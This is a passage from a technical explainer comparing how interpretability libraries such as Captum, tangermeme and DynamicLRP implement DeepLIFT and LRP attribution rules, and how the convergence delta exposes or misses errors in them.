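For networks that contain only linear layers, convolutions and single-input nonlinearities, DeepExplain and DeepExplainer give the same scores as the original package with Rescale. The two tools differ in speed because DeepExplain processes many inputs at once against one baseline, while DeepExplainer processes one input at a time against all its baselines. kundajelab therefore recommends DeepExplain for many inputs with few baselines. It recommends DeepExplainer for many baselines, or for networks that multiply activations.

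When a network ends in a softmax, the original package and innsight explain the softmax's inputs by default. A feature that raises all of these inputs equally does not change the probabilities, but it still receives a score for each class. To prevent this, kundajelab suggests subtracting the average of the softmax's inputs from each of them, which one can do by adjusting the last layer's weights.

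By default, innsight passes a max-pooling layer's contribution to the largest value. According to *R/DeepLift.R*, this breaks completeness if the largest value is in a different position for the baseline than for the input. The alternative setting treats the layer as average-pooling on the backward pass.

Libraries sometimes simplify the rules they include. A user reported on GitHub that Captum's version of the z+ rule for LRP removes negative weights, when it should remove negative contributions. The two are equivalent only if all inputs are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. For a unit with inputs of 3 and −2, weights of 1 and a relevance of 1, the z+ rule assigns the inputs relevances of 1 and 0. Removing only negative weights assigns them 3 and −2, which are inflated scores of the kind the rule was meant to prevent.

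### Operations outside Captum's modules

Captum originally attached its overrides only to modules, the named building blocks of a PyTorch model. But a programmer can also apply a ReLU with a function call or multiply two quantities directly. These operations do not create a module, so Captum used the ordinary derivative for them and gave no warning.

By June 2026, Captum's source code also intercepted many such calls while the model ran. It applied the Rescale ratio to common activation functions, exponentials, squares and reciprocal square roots, and had rules for products, divisions, matrix products, maxima, minima and softmax.

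The list still omits SiLU, the activation function in many recent language models, though it includes GELU. It also omits PyTorch's built-in layer normalisation, which therefore keeps its ordinary derivative. Captum does apply its rules to RMSNorm if a programmer writes it out as a square, a mean, a reciprocal square root and a product, because the mean is linear and the other operations are on the list.

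The source code does not record which release introduced this change. According to piwheels' *captum*, version 0.8.0 came out in March 2025 and version 0.9.0 in April 2026. Users can check whether their copy includes it by searching `deep_lift.py` for `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`, the class that intercepts the calls.

Captum also stops with an error if a network uses the same module more than once. A programmer may create one ReLU module and apply it after several layers, which does not change the model's output. But Captum stores the values for the Rescale ratio on the module, so a second use overwrites the values from the first. The user has to create a separate module for each use.

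Softmax has been harder to get right. Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init* reproduces a 2020 bug report in which a user turned BERT's softmax into a module so that Captum's softmax rule would apply. The difference between the sum of the scores and the change in the output went from −1.9 to about −12.4 million. One of Captum's developers later found in a small example that the scores added up correctly only with the ordinary Rescale ratio. Captum's June 2026 code uses that ratio for softmax modules.

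The ratio fixed that example, but it treats each softmax output as a function of the corresponding input alone. Suppose two inputs go from (0, 0) to (0, ln 3). The first output falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because the second input has risen. The ratio attributes none of this fall to the second input, and the first input has not changed, so both scores for the first output are zero instead of adding up to −0.25.

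If the first input had instead risen by 0.001, it would have received the whole change, with a multiplier of about −250. A multiplier that large can produce huge scores if the small rise came from large contributions that nearly cancelled. The June 2026 rule for softmax function calls has the same problem, because it first subtracts the largest input and then corrects each input separately for that shift.

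### The convergence delta

Users can detect many of these errors by checking completeness. The convergence delta is the sum of the scores minus the change in the output:

delta = Σ scores − [f(x) − f(x′)]

Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes the delta's absolute value as an approximation error. That is right for integrated gradients, where a large delta usually means that the calculation used too few points. Rescale doesn't use such points, so its delta should be zero apart from rounding. A larger value means that some operation received the wrong multiplier.

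The same page compares the two methods on a toy model, where they give identical scores. The model has only one layer of ReLUs, and the methods always agree in that case, so the result is not evidence that they agree in general.

tangermeme's tutorial gives a more realistic example of what the delta can reveal. It uses BPNet, a convolutional network that reads 2,114 letters of DNA. This version predicts how much the protein GATA2 binds to the sequence and how the binding is distributed over 1,000 positions. The tutorial placed a strong binding motif, AGATAAG, in a random sequence and used 20 shuffled copies as baselines.

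For the total amount of binding, tangermeme and Captum gave the same scores, with deltas of around 10⁻⁷. To explain the distribution, the tutorial multiplied the network's output at each position by its softmax probability and added up the products. Neither library had a rule for this multiplication, so both used the ordinary gradient, which double-counts, and the deltas rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. tangermeme issued a warning, but Captum did not.

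The incorrect scores still looked plausible because they highlighted the strong motif much as the correct scores did, only with larger values. The tutorial then tested GATAA, a weaker version of the motif. The incorrect scores highlighted it too, but the correct scores did not. The network's predicted distribution showed little sign of binding there, so a researcher who relied on the incorrect scores would have overestimated the weaker motif's effect.

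Users of tangermeme can fix this by registering the layer that contains the product, which reduced the deltas to below 10⁻⁶. The tutorial's developer found no way to do so in Captum except by editing an internal list. Captum's newer rules for products should handle this case without registration, but the tutorial used an earlier version.

Registering a layer can make the delta small without making the scores right. In the tutorial, the registered layer multiplies each position's output by its softmax probability, which depends on the outputs at all positions. The rule in tangermeme treats this product as a function of that position's output alone. The scores therefore add up, which keeps the delta small, but the rule ignores how each position's output affects the probabilities at the other positions.

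A delta can also be large when the scores are right. Genomics researchers often correct the scores to account for the constraint that each position in a sequence must contain exactly one of the four letters. Captum applies such corrections before it computes the delta, so the deltas in the tutorial were between −2.3 and −3.8 even though the scores were right. Captum's documentation warns that the check may not hold with custom corrections. tangermeme avoids the problem by computing the delta before applying the corrections.

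The size of the deltas also depends on the hardware and numerical precision. On the tutorial's graphics card, they were mostly between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁷ on an ordinary processor. With 64-bit numbers, both fell to around 10⁻¹⁶. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that deltas routinely above 0.01 suggest a missing rule, while those below 0.001 are probably rounding error.

### Errors that the delta cannot detect

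A delta of zero shows only that the total is right, so the check misses cancellation problems like the one in the minimum network. It also can't detect differences caused by how a programmer wrote the model. The formulas in Captum's June 2026 code give several examples.

| Operation | Change in inputs | Written one way | Written another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | (0, 2) to (3, 1) | Max-pooling: (1, 0) | Two-input maximum: (1.5, −0.5) |
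| Minimum | (0, 0) to (3, 1) | i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2): (0, 1) | Two-input minimum: (0.5, 0.5) |
| First output of a softmax | (0, 0) to (ln 3, ln 2) | Module: (0.1, 0) | Function call: (0, 0.1) |

Both versions of each operation compute the same output and have a delta of zero. For the softmax, the two versions give all the credit to opposite inputs, and neither result is close to the exact Shapley values.

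Better rules for individual operations can only partly replace RevealCancel. For example, if a programmer calls the two-input minimum directly, Captum computes the Shapley values. But if a network learns to compute a minimum during training, it does so with weights and ReLUs, and Captum applies Rescale to each ReLU.

### Rules for each operation in LRP

LRP libraries have a similar problem with new kinds of layer. Zennit, which Anders and colleagues describe, attaches LRP rules to PyTorch modules. AttnLRP's library builds on Zennit. According to *Always Keep Your Promises* (December 2025), the AttnLRP library needs a modified copy of each model's code and supports only certain architectures, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, BERT and GPT-2.

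*Always Keep Your Promises* proposes an alternative called DynamicLRP, which assigns a rule to each elementary operation, such as an addition or a matrix product. When PyTorch runs a model, it records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients later. DynamicLRP goes through the same graph in reverse but applies LRP rules instead of derivatives. A new architecture needs no new code if all its operations already have rules.

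The difficulty is that the graph stores only what gradients need. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1 whatever the values of a and b, so PyTorch has no reason to keep those values. LRP needs them to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP solves this with a placeholder, which it calls a promise:

1. At the addition, it records the relevance of c and postpones the division.
2. It continues down the graph until it reaches operations whose stored values allow it to recover a and b.
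3. It repeats the forward calculations from there up to the addition, which gives the missing values.
4. It divides the relevance of c and applies the rules for the operations that it passed on the way down.

When residual (skip) connections make two placeholders wait for each other, DynamicLRP lets them search ahead before the relevance from other paths has arrived.

The developers wrote rules for 47 kinds of operation and tested them on 15 models for images, text and sound. They report that the rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the models' graphs, or 99.92%. (The figures for the individual models add up to 30,865 operations, but the percentage is the same.) Of the 25 operations without a rule, 24 were a variant of the operation that splits a list of numbers, all in the language model Mamba.

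A rule can cover an operation and still divide relevance poorly. For an addition, the paper suggests sharing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the terms. If a is 3, b is −1 and their sum has a relevance of 2, a receives 1.5 and b receives 0.5. The basic LRP rule would give them 3 and −1. Using absolute values prevents inflated scores but hides that b lowered the sum.

The paper compares DynamicLRP with existing libraries on two image models. Its faithfulness score measures how much better a model preserves its prediction when the least relevant pixels are removed first rather than the most relevant ones, so higher is better.

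| Model | Library | Faithfulness | Iterations per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| VGG-16 | Zennit | 1.69 | 29.41 | 1.4 GB |
| VGG-16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.79 | 2.3 GB |

DynamicLRP was faster on one model and slower on the other, and it used over 60% more memory on both. AttnLRP's library saves memory by keeping only the parts of the graph that its rules need.

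The equal faithfulness on ViT-B/16 is expected, because the developers set DynamicLRP's rules to behave like AttnLRP's, including the option to skip the softmax. The small gain on VGG-16 probably comes from a difference in the rules or their settings, since two correct programs that apply the same rules should produce the same scores.

DynamicLRP includes neither of DeepLIFT's rules. But its backward pass is separate from the framework's gradient calculation, so it is not limited to one number per value. A library with this design could in principle carry RevealCancel's two multipliers through the graph, although it would also need the baseline values and a rule for splitting contributions at every linear operation.
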